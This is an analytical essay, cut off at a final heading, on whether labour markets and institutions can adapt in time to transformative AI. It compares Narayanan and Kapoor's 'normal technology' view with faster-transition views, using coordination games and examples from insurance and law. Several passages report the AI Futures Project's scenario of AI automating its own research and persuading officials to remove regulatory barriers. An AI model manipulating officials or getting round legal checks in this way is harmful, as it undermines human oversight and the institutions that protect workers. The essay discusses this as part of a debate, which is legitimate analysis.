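# Whether economies can adapt in time to transformative AI: coordination, institutions and the speed of change in work

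## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists and AI researchers disagree about when it will arrive. They disagree at least as much about how fast firms would adopt it, how many people would lose work, and whether labour markets and public institutions could reorganise quickly enough to cope.

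Suppose that within a few years AI could do most office work, including reading documents, making routine decisions, writing letters and updating records. Jobs and pay would not change immediately, because firms would first have to buy the software, connect it to their own records and divide the remaining work differently among their staff. Regulators would have to permit its use for some decisions, and suppliers and customers would have to work with it. The effect on incomes would then depend on others, including legislators, colleges, unions and the employers who might hire those who had lost their jobs. The question is how long these changes would take, and whether the ones that protect workers would come before the ones that displace them.

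### From a new method to a changed workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's development and spread into four steps. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and deepens, including any changes in organisation, law and custom it requires. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the steps with one case: language models, an AI code editor, individuals who build simple apps with it, and software tailored to each user.

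The example of an imaginary insurer shows who has to act at each point. The insurer employs several hundred people to settle claims for burst pipes and storm damage. For each claim, a handler looks at photographs and a builder's estimate, checks the policy, judges whether the estimate is reasonable, and pays, refuses or asks for more information. Then an AI laboratory trains a model that can do all of this on test cases. To train it, the laboratory needed chips, data and money, but nothing from the insurance industry.

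A software company must then build a product around the model, which is where the delays begin. The company needs old claims files to test on, but Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate* that business data typically sits in dozens of programs and ageing systems, often in incompatible formats. Some of what the handlers know, such as which builders pad their estimates, is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such knowledge forces developers to learn sector by sector, and perhaps firm by firm for complex tasks.

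The insurer's head of claims must then decide whether to sign the contract, and waits for error rates on the firm's own cases and for lawyers to say who is liable when the system wrongly refuses a claim. Signing may change very little, because if a handler still has to check every decision, the insurer has adopted AI but employs as many people as before. Tawil notes that people may still have to check all of a model's work even when it is right 99 per cent of the time.

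Larger effects need complementary change, the economists' term for the new skills, equipment, work organisation or rules without which a technology yields little. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a model in which managers underuse very capable AI at first. Its main benefit is solving non-routine problems, and most workflows are designed so that nobody has to solve such problems. An insurer's claims desk is one such workflow. To get more from the software, the insurer would have to settle small claims within minutes, move its staff to disputed claims and take machine-readable estimates from builders. The builders would need new software too, and auditors and courts would have to accept the records. At this stage, the number of claims handlers falls or they do different work.

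Insurance offers some evidence on the length of the lag. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list of about 50 applications, including insurance risk prediction, that use machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design underlying large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this to safety, because complex models are harder to test for every condition they may meet. But the list covers decisions in which a mistake can seriously harm someone. Drafting letters and sorting claims documents carry less risk, so an insurer could adopt AI faster for those tasks than for predicting risk.

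Displacement is the loss of a job or of tasks to automation. If a handler loses her job this way, her income depends on unemployment insurance, the retraining open to her and the licensing rules of whatever occupation she tries next. Institutional adaptation is change in the laws, public programmes, professional rules, schools and bargaining arrangements that govern work and income. The people who can make these changes usually want evidence of harm first, and then need a budget and a majority.

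### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgement, he added some concrete tests. One is whether AI can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or for more than half of all wages.

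Others define transformative AI by growth. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, use growth in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their threshold is growth of at least 3 to 5 times the historical average. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute, takes the postwar American average as 1 per cent a year, which would put the threshold at 3 to 5 per cent. An earlier draft of the research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), also lists a much higher threshold that some observers use, output growth of at least 30 per cent a year.

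The same draft lists definitions based on the share of work AI can do, such as 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. It notes a weakness in them, which is that the set of tasks people do changes as machines take some over; machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did in 1800. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has the strictest definition, which requires machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans. This makes transformative AI a more demanding standard than artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks), whereas Karnofsky meant it to be a less demanding one.

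AI could meet a test based on its capabilities years before productivity statistics rose, because a growth test also requires firms to have used the technology well. Definitions also differ in how large a change they require. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the word "transformative" to electricity and the internet, which are general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) requires a larger change than electricity brought, because electricity alone did not raise measures of human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) criticizes this ambiguity. So two people who give different dates for "transformative" effects may partly be forecasting different things.

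### Three clocks

It helps to distinguish how fast AI capabilities arrive, how fast their use spreads (diffusion), and how fast institutions adapt. Korinek and colleagues represent capability by the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, and diffusion by the share of cases in which people actually use AI for those tasks. They then multiply the two. For mid-2026 they use 14 per cent and 10 per cent, so AI has a part in about 1.4 per cent of all work. In their three scenarios for 2030, to which they attach no probabilities, that share is 4, 12 and 30 per cent.

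Because the two shares are multiplied, fast progress in capability cannot make up for very slow adoption. In the most extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and people use it in 60 per cent of cases. If they used it in only 20 per cent of cases, as in the mildest scenario, AI would take part in 10 per cent of work, less than in the middle scenario. The starting figure for capability is probably too low, because it comes from tasks for which people already made significant use of Anthropic's model Claude in late 2025 and leaves out tasks the model could have done but was rarely asked to do.

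The dates in this table are invented to show what the third clock adds. Suppose governments start building income support and retraining for displaced office workers in 2027. The work takes thirteen years in every row except the last, where it takes four.

| | AI can do most office work | Most offices have reorganised around it | Support works at scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability | 2045 | 2049 | 2040 | 9 years to spare |
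| Fast capability, slow diffusion | 2028 | 2052 | 2040 | 12 years to spare |
| Fast capability, fast diffusion | 2028 | 2032 | 2040 | 8 years late |
| Everything fast | 2028 | 2032 | 2031 | 1 year to spare |

The capability arrives in 2028 in three of the four rows, yet their outcomes range from comfortably in time to badly late. The difference depends on the gap between diffusion and support. The table optimistically assumes that governments start before the damage shows. If they start only when half the offices have reorganised, the government response in the slow-diffusion case begins in 2040 and ends in 2053, a year late even though the transition lasted a quarter of a century.

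The pace of AI diffusion and the pace of institutional adaptation are not independent. A licensing rule that requires a human to sign off each refused claim slows diffusion, which gives a retraining programme more time to prepare. Repealing the rule without changing the programme is also an institutional adaptation, but it shortens the time available.

### Two ways in which firms depend on each other

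A coordination problem arises when each actor's result depends on what others do, and separate decisions can leave them all worse off. Such problems can hold automation back or push it too far.

Suppose the imaginary insurer has a rival of the same size. Automatic settlement is profitable only if builders send their estimates in a common electronic form, and builders will replace their software only if both insurers ask for it. In each cell below, the first number is insurer A's yearly profit in millions and the second is insurer B's.

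| | B adopts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Waiting earns A 2 whatever B does, while adopting earns it 4 if B adopts and nothing if B waits. There are therefore two stable outcomes, both adopting and both waiting, because neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. Both firms prefer the first, and economists call being stuck in the second a coordination failure. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, call the underlying condition strategic complementarity: the more others do something, the more each gains by doing it. Which outcome occurs then depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should adopt if it thinks B is more likely than not to adopt, so a shared data standard with a believable start date might be enough to get both firms to move.

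An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decider ignores. Ignored costs have the opposite effect to ignored benefits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies an externality that arises because laid-off workers are also customers. For example, suppose two large firms sell to the people they employ, and each earns 10 if neither automates. Automating saves a firm 4 in costs but reduces customer spending by 6. The firms share the market equally, so each loses 3 in sales.

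| | B automates | B keeps its staff |
|---|---|---|
| **A automates** | 8, 8 | 11, 7 |
| **A keeps its staff** | 7, 11 | 10, 10 |

A earns 1 more by automating, whether B automates (8 instead of 7) or not (11 instead of 10). B faces the same choice, so both automate and each earns 8 when each could have earned 10. This is over-automation, meaning more automation than is best for the firms, or for society, taken together. In the paper's notation, *s* is the saving per automated task, *ℓ* is the spending lost per automated task, and *N* is the number of firms. When every task is equally easy to automate, the trap exists whenever *ℓ/N* < *s* < *ℓ*, which here means a saving between 3 and 6. Above 6, the firms do better if both automate, but workers whose lost wages nobody replaces are still worse off.

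A needs to know what B will do in the insurers' game, but not in the automation game, where automating is A's best choice whatever B does. A promise from B therefore achieves nothing in the automation game. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas draw this distinction. Even if all the firms agree that they would earn more by all holding back, none has a reason to do so. Changing the payoffs would change their behaviour. If each firm that automates had to pay a charge of 3, equal to the cost it imposes on its rival, keeping its staff would be the better choice whatever the other firm did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their mechanism the mirror image of the "big push" models of economic development, in which investments that lose money for one industry alone would be profitable if many industries made them together.

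Both games can occur in the same industry, one after the other. Firms hold back while their suppliers' systems are incompatible. Once a common standard exists, each firm may have reason to automate quickly and ignore the harm to the others. Slow early adoption is therefore weak evidence that the whole transition will be slow, and a government that gets firms to stop waiting may set off a race to automate.

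### Three positions

Tawil sorts the wider debate over jobs by how fast people expect AI to improve and spread, and by how strongly they expect it to create new work. There are three main positions on whether there is time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people, organisations and institutions limit how fast AI spreads, so its economic effects will unfold over decades. Korinek and others hold that AI could transform the economy far faster than earlier technologies did, and that institutions will be too late unless preparation starts now. This is also the position of the more than 200 economists and AI researchers who signed the statement presented in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas hold that competition gives firms reason to automate more than is best even for their own profits, and that seeing the danger does not stop them.

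## The view that institutions will spread AI's effects over decades

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They expect AI to change work as thoroughly as industrial machinery did, but over decades. By "normal", they mean that AI will affect the economy as other powerful technologies have, through people and organisations that decide how to use it. This is their median outcome, and they don't give a probability for it.

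Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later reduced the argument to a chain of cause and effect. It comes down to four claims:

1. AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, rather than when a laboratory develops it.
2. Four stages lie between a new AI method and its effect on the economy, and each has its own speed limits.
3. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, in people, organisations and laws.
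4. A better AI system therefore does not remove them.

### What the argument assumes

For jobs, the claim about deployment is almost true by definition, since a claims handler keeps her pay as long as the model that could replace her is unused. There are two exceptions. Managers may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. And an AI laboratory can use its own model as soon as training ends, so AI research could change before any other industry does. Some harms also do not depend on slow deployment. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay on the authors' website, acknowledges that an attacker can skip organisational adoption entirely.

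Narayanan's slides pair each of the four stages with its own kind of evidence. The limits in the last column come from the slides and the original essay.

| Stage | Evidence of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas; computing is costly |
| Products | Trials of professionals working with the product | Unreliability; unwritten knowledge; costly mistakes |
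| Early adoption | Surveys of use | Users have to learn; risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the excitement about AI comes from treating test scores as evidence of how useful a model would be in real work. Their example is the bar exam, which mostly tests recalling and applying legal knowledge. Language models are good at this, so a high score shows little about whether a model could do a lawyer's job.

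The stages can slow the economy down only if firms cannot skip them. A new insurer founded around AI would have no claims handlers to retrain and no old systems to connect, but it would still need a licence, capital and customers willing to switch. How fast an industry changes may therefore depend on how easily new firms can enter it.

The step from the third claim to the fourth is the weakest. A better AI system can loosen some limits that lie outside it. For example, a model that writes good code can connect itself to an insurer's ageing software, though it cannot repeal a licensing statute. To get from "many limits are external" to "decades", Narayanan and Kapoor need the limits that AI cannot loosen to slow its effects that much on their own. They also say that many of the limits *should* be external, so their argument is partly a recommendation about limits that people can choose to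 keep.

### Reliability and learning from costly mistakes

Epic, a company whose software hospitals use for patient records, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the training inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in old records this input strongly indicated which patients had sepsis. The tool was meant to warn doctors early, so in hospitals it could not rely on that input.

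A more powerful model would have used the same clue and perhaps scored better in the tests. The case therefore supports the claim that capability alone does not make a product work, but it does not show that the problem will last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing methods for such models to improve, and AI could do some of the auditing.

They use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. An AI agent that gets 99 of every 100 steps right, with independent errors, will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. If it gets 999 of every 1,000 steps right, the figure rises to 95 per cent. The gap is largely a limitation of the AI system itself, and better models have narrowed it since the essay appeared. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a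 team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. They found the claim poorly documented, but agreed there was growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

Learning from experience is slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed them to drive in more realistic conditions, and driving there produced better data for improving the software. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. Suppose a developer can safely drive ten times as many miles in each round as in the last, and a round takes two years. Going from 10,000 miles to 100 million then takes eight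 years, however quickly the developer can retrain the model. Better AI helps only if it learns more from each mile, so that fewer rounds are needed.

The history of self-driving cars probably overstates the delay for most office tasks. An insurer can test a system on thousands of old claims without harming anyone, but old records can mislead, as they misled Epic's developers. A safer test is to run the system alongside the claims handlers for some months and compare its decisions with theirs. That still takes far less time than the two decades spent on self-driving cars.

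Whether firms wait for good test results also depends on whether they are held responsible for their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Waymo, the self-driving company with the best safety record, also leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety caused much of this difference. Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. One reason is that people can rarely trace a social harm to an algorithm, whereas a crash can usually be traced to a car. A customer whose insurance claim is wrongly refused knows about the refusal but may never learn that software caused it, so an insurer might have less reason to be careful than Waymo does.

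### Users, organisations and laws

People do not always use a product well just because it is available. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. Users had to know that these models existed and when to choose them. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. The example supports their view that people change their habits slowly, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove the need to learn for every user at once.

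Organisations and laws are harder to change because many people have to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor write that users' behaviour tends to change slowly but predictably, whereas they consider solving coordination problems and reforming institutions much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become plain. No airline, controller or passenger can modernise the system alone.

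Learning is more predictable than reform because millions of users learn separately, some early and some late, so the average changes smoothly. A reform depends on a few joint decisions that may come next year or never. In the earlier example, the two insurers and their builders could wait indefinitely for a common data standard, then all switch within months once one existed.

This uncertainty supports the forecast of decades but also weakens it, because reform can come suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give two examples of rules that sped up the adoption of a technology. In 2000 the US ESIGN Act gave electronic signatures and records legal force, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. If governments clarified the liability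 rules for AI in the same way, firms now waiting for legal certainty could all adopt it at around the same time.

### Law as a test case

The authors' most detailed study of these barriers concerns American legal services. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that better AI will not by default make it cheaper for clients to get the results they want. The obstacles they identify are professional regulation, the contest between opposing lawyers, and the limited time of the people who make the decisions.

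Regulation of legal services matters most to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Debt collectors in the United States filed about 4 million lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993. More than 70 per cent of defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. Defendants in New York can respond by ticking boxes on a form, but one box is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. Upsolve, a non-profit organisation, trained volunteers to help people with the form, then asked a federal court to protect them from the state's ban on practising law without a licence. It won, but an appeals court overturned the ruling because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. A chatbot could easily explain the form, but it remains unclear whether a company or charity may lawfully offer one for that purpose.

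Competition between opposing lawyers, by contrast, can cancel out the gains from AI even when everyone adopts it. Curl and colleagues distinguish what lawyers produce, such as briefs and contracts, from what clients want, such as a favourable settlement. If both sides use AI to write more and better briefs, neither gains an advantage and both have more to read. As in the automation game, each side does better by escalating, but both end up paying more.

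They compare this with what happened when documents became digital. Before trial, each side must give the other relevant documents. Software made searching easier, but there was far more to search, and lawyers could use large requests to run up their opponents' costs. Among Fortune 200 companies, average yearly litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues caution that the evidence is too thin to show what digitisation itself caused. There was no obvious collapse in costs, but the figures don't show what costs would have been if documents had stayed on paper.

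Judges' time could become the next constraint. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, whom Curl and colleagues cite, roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation two to five times. He calculates that moving all civil legal aid funding, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by 30 per cent at most. Courts could let AI decide some cases, and Curl and colleagues favour trying this in arbitration when both parties freely agree. They oppose replacing judges and acknowledge that this is a value judgement.

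Reform can be unpredictable, as it was in the neighbouring states of Utah and Arizona, which both loosened their rules to let new kinds of business offer legal services. Utah's regulator received only twenty complaints in total, but lawyers and business groups in both states asked the courts to restrict the experiments. Arizona's Supreme Court refused, and the number of authorised providers grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah's court tightened the entry requirements, and the number fell from 39 to 11. The quality of the available AI was the same in both states, so it could not have been used to predict both results.

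Law is a favourable case for the theory, though, because it combines licensing, opponents who gain from each other's losses, and decisions that many people want a human to make. Most office work has at most one of these. Even within law, a 2017 survey found that lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an average eight-hour day on billable work. They spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administration and collecting payments. AI could take over a lot of that without any change to the rules on legal practice, and Curl and colleagues see this as one way AI might lower costs. So legal secretaries and billing clerks may have much less time to adapt than lawyers do.

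### Why slow diffusion is also a cost

Delay gives workers and governments time, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it is always worth preserving. Each year without reform, more people lose debt cases that they could have won. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to keeping things as they are for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers. They also criticise people who point out that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs without asking whether the trials could be made faster.

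The original essay recommends several ways to speed diffusion, including open government data, training and clearer liability rules. It also recommends stronger safety nets and compensation for people who lose from automation. Faster diffusion shortens the time available to prepare, whether or not governments adopt these protections. The forecast of decades therefore depends partly on governments not adopting all of the essay's recommendations, or adopting them slowly.

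### What would refute the view

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think new capabilities would refute their view. They wrote that disappointment with GPT-5 should not make anyone more sympathetic to it, and that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone less so. They call their central claim almost tautological to people who share their way of thinking. This protects the argument from a good deal of evidence, so it is more important to say what evidence would count.

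Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both forecasts rest on the broader idea that human performance at such tasks is already close to the best possible, so clear evidence of AI beating trained people at either task would count against that idea. The persuasion forecast is hard to test. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* tested, among other things, whether language models could persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity willingly, so the result need not show whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

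Such evidence would not undermine the economic argument, which is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. The persuasion forecast belongs mainly to their argument about safety, which a reader can accept or reject independently of the economic one. The safety argument is that people can keep control of AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right aims.

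However, AI's capability does affect how the transition ends. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI systems. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that there is no reason to think AI cannot manage other AI systems too. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train the next model on the recordings. If that works, supervision will not provide lasting employment. The recordings would also capture some of the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor count among the limits on speed, but licensing rules would remain and hospitals might still not trust the resulting systems.

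Rapid adoption in consequential work would be much stronger evidence against the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of it, even where no regulation prevented it, and called the adoption rate of new applications a key measure to watch. For example, most insurers might let AI refuse claims without human review within two years of the first workable product, and cut their claims departments to match. If a few industries changed this quickly, it would be hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades.

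Researchers could also compare successive generations of AI by measuring, for each one, the time between the first reliable product and the reorganisation of the offices that use it. If this lag stayed the same while models improved greatly, the limits would indeed be external, but if it shrank with each generation, better AI would be removing them.

Ordinary economic statistics are weaker evidence at this stage. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market in 2026, citing average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect those figures, but someone who expected a sudden acceleration in 2028 would have predicted the same ones for 2026.

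The authors have become more explicit that a discontinuity could undermine their framework. In the 2025 guide they argued that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave as an example recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

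Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which plans to measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to close that gap soon and disputes that human institutions would still determine the pace of change after that.

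## The view that AI will move faster than institutions can

Two groups argue, for different reasons, that the economy has only years to prepare. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will speed up AI research until it produces systems that can overcome most of the obstacles to their own use. Economists such as Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal assume only that AI keeps improving quickly while governments reform slowly, so they could be right even if AI never automates its own development.

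### A loop in AI research

The AI Futures Project expected a feedback loop to begin within two to ten years, in which AI companies would use their models to do AI research, the research would produce better models, and those models would do the next round faster. The usual barriers to adoption hardly apply to this research, because AI companies face little regulation and their staff already know how to use the newest models. The process would end with AI far more capable than any human expert. Its owners could then use it to address the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

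Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research brings proportionally more progress. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that it is harder for new ideas to gain influence in fields that publish more papers. They also expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase will be gradual in the mathematical sense, but expects it to be very steep. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast the increase will be, which researchers can measure at least roughly.

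### Why slow reform may be enough

Korinek, a University of Virginia economist on leave at Anthropic, said in a comment that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published in July 2026 that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them a few years. He concluded that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Agrawal, of the University of Toronto, added that existing institutions suit a world without highly accurate machine prediction. In his view, whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth depends on how societies redesign those institutions.

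Neither economist has to assume that offices will reorganise within a few years, because the decision can be urgent even if AI spreads slowly. If AI takes twenty years to change most offices, and income support and retraining take thirteen years to build, governments have seven years to start building them.

Korinek's point about certainty is similar to the case for insurance. A government that thinks a fast transition has a one-in-five chance of happening should still prepare for it if preparing costs less than a fifth of the harm it would prevent. This calculation depends on an estimate of how much harm preparation would prevent, and a retraining programme designed for the wrong occupations might prevent very little.

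### The reply to the forecast of decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that AI spreads slowly in consequential work is their list of about 50 uses of machine learning. The AI Futures Project replies that the list covers the most cautious adopters, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. To adopt a tool for predicting sepsis, a hospital had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors. By contrast, in 2025 the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, and the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

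The boldest adopter sets the pace only if others have to follow. If one insurer settles claims at half the cost, its rivals must match its prices or lose customers. But Narayanan and Kapoor point to regulation that binds bold and cautious firms alike, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. The self-driving company Cruise was also bold, and it lost its licence. X could put Grok back because Grok's mistakes did the company little harm, so the argument from bold adopters is strongest for work in which a firm suffers little from its mistakes.

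The AI Futures Project also argues that people start using AI without waiting for their institutions. It cites surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. A doctor who co-wrote the essay reports that he and his colleagues type in treatment plans and ask what they have missed, which they can do without their hospitals buying anything.

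Narayanan and Kapoor respond that although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults after three years, but they were expensive, whereas a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

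For jobs, though, hours matter a good deal. A claims handler who saves ten minutes a day with a chatbot still has her job, and her employer may never find out. Individual use threatens employment more directly when the users are customers. The essay quotes Reddit users who tell each other to skip the doctor and ask ChatGPT. If enough customers stop paying for a service, the people who provide it lose work even though no employer has reorganised anything.

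Another part of the reply is that a general system that works through language needs little integration. A lawyer can ask it questions as she would ask a paralegal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers now need much less effort to build some applications, such as translation, but they see no such trend in work where errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. If the AI Futures Project is right about office work, workers could be displaced before the productivity gains arrive. An insurer that could add AI to its claims desk like a new colleague could cut staff without redesigning the work, but most of the gains should come from redesign.

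The two sides also disagree about learning. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but the AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It takes this difference as a sign that AI learned inefficiently from its data, a problem that better AI could fix. A reader commenting on the essay objects that teenagers may be reusing abilities they already have, such as balance and steering towards what they look at.

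Even a system that learns quickly has to be tested for safety. Suppose an insurer will accept one serious error in 10,000 claims. To be 95 per cent confident that the system is at least that reliable, the insurer must see it handle about 30,000 claims in a row without such an error, however fast the system learned. A large insurer could collect that many in months by running the system alongside its staff. A developer of surgical robots would need longer to gather comparable evidence, and faster learning would do little to shorten the wait.

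Finally, the AI Futures Project thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other actors. It cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. It acknowledges that factories will be harder to change because they need robots and new equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor don't address the point about armed forces, because they exclude military AI from their analysis. On AI companies, they reply that their argument would hold no matter how fast AI methods improved.

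None of these three actors employs many claims handlers, so they could affect ordinary jobs mainly by making AI more capable or by changing the rules for everyone else. The AI Futures Project's argument therefore depends partly on AI being able to influence officials. Narayanan and Kapoor think humans are already near the limit of persuasion. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best humans should mark that limit, and points out that forecasters improved repeatedly after experts might have thought forecasting had reached a ceiling. If AI did become far more persuasive than human lobbyists, it could weaken the legal barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. AI could also help officials design income support, but a legislature would still have to vote for the money.

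### Whether new firms can replace slow ones

The forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy assumes delays that come mostly from existing organisations, which have to change their software, staff and habits. The economy could change sooner if new firms can take those organisations' customers. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument that slow adopters matter little. It points out that some government archives still resist computers, but politicians who were good at using Twitter have won elections.

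Suppose a new insurer settles nearly all claims by software. If claims handling accounts for a tenth of the premium, automating it can cut the price by at most a tenth, so assume the new insurer charges 8 per cent less than its rivals. Its growth depends on how many customers shop around. If 10 per cent of its rivals' customers do so each year and it wins half of them, it takes between thirteen and fourteen years to win half the market. If 30 per cent shop around, it takes just over four. Both figures assume that no customer ever goes back and that the older insurers never match its price.

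The newcomer also needs a licence before it can sell any policies. If the regulator requires a person to review every refused claim, the newcomer loses part of its cost advantage. It needs enough capital to pay claims in a bad year. That amount grows with the number of policies, so investors must commit more money before anyone knows whether the firm prices risk well. Customers also have to trust the firm to pay their claims later, and a low price from an unknown company can make them suspicious.

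A new firm can avoid much of this by selling to the older insurers. It could run an insurer's claims desk for a fixed fee per claim, while the insurer kept its licence, capital and customers. The insurer would still have to sign the contract and be responsible for wrongly refused claims, but it would not have to reorganise the desk. Businesses that sell translations or marketing copy have even less protection, because a rival needs no licence and little capital, and a customer can test the rival's work in an afternoon.

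How quickly new firms replace existing ones also determines what happens to staff. An insurer that loses 5 per cent of its customers a year can probably shrink by not replacing people who leave. At 15 per cent a year it would probably have to dismiss people, and several insurers might do so at once. New firms could avoid the delays of existing organisations in lightly regulated services within a few years, but their entry is a much weaker reason to expect rapid change in insurance, medicine or law.

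### "We Must Act Now"

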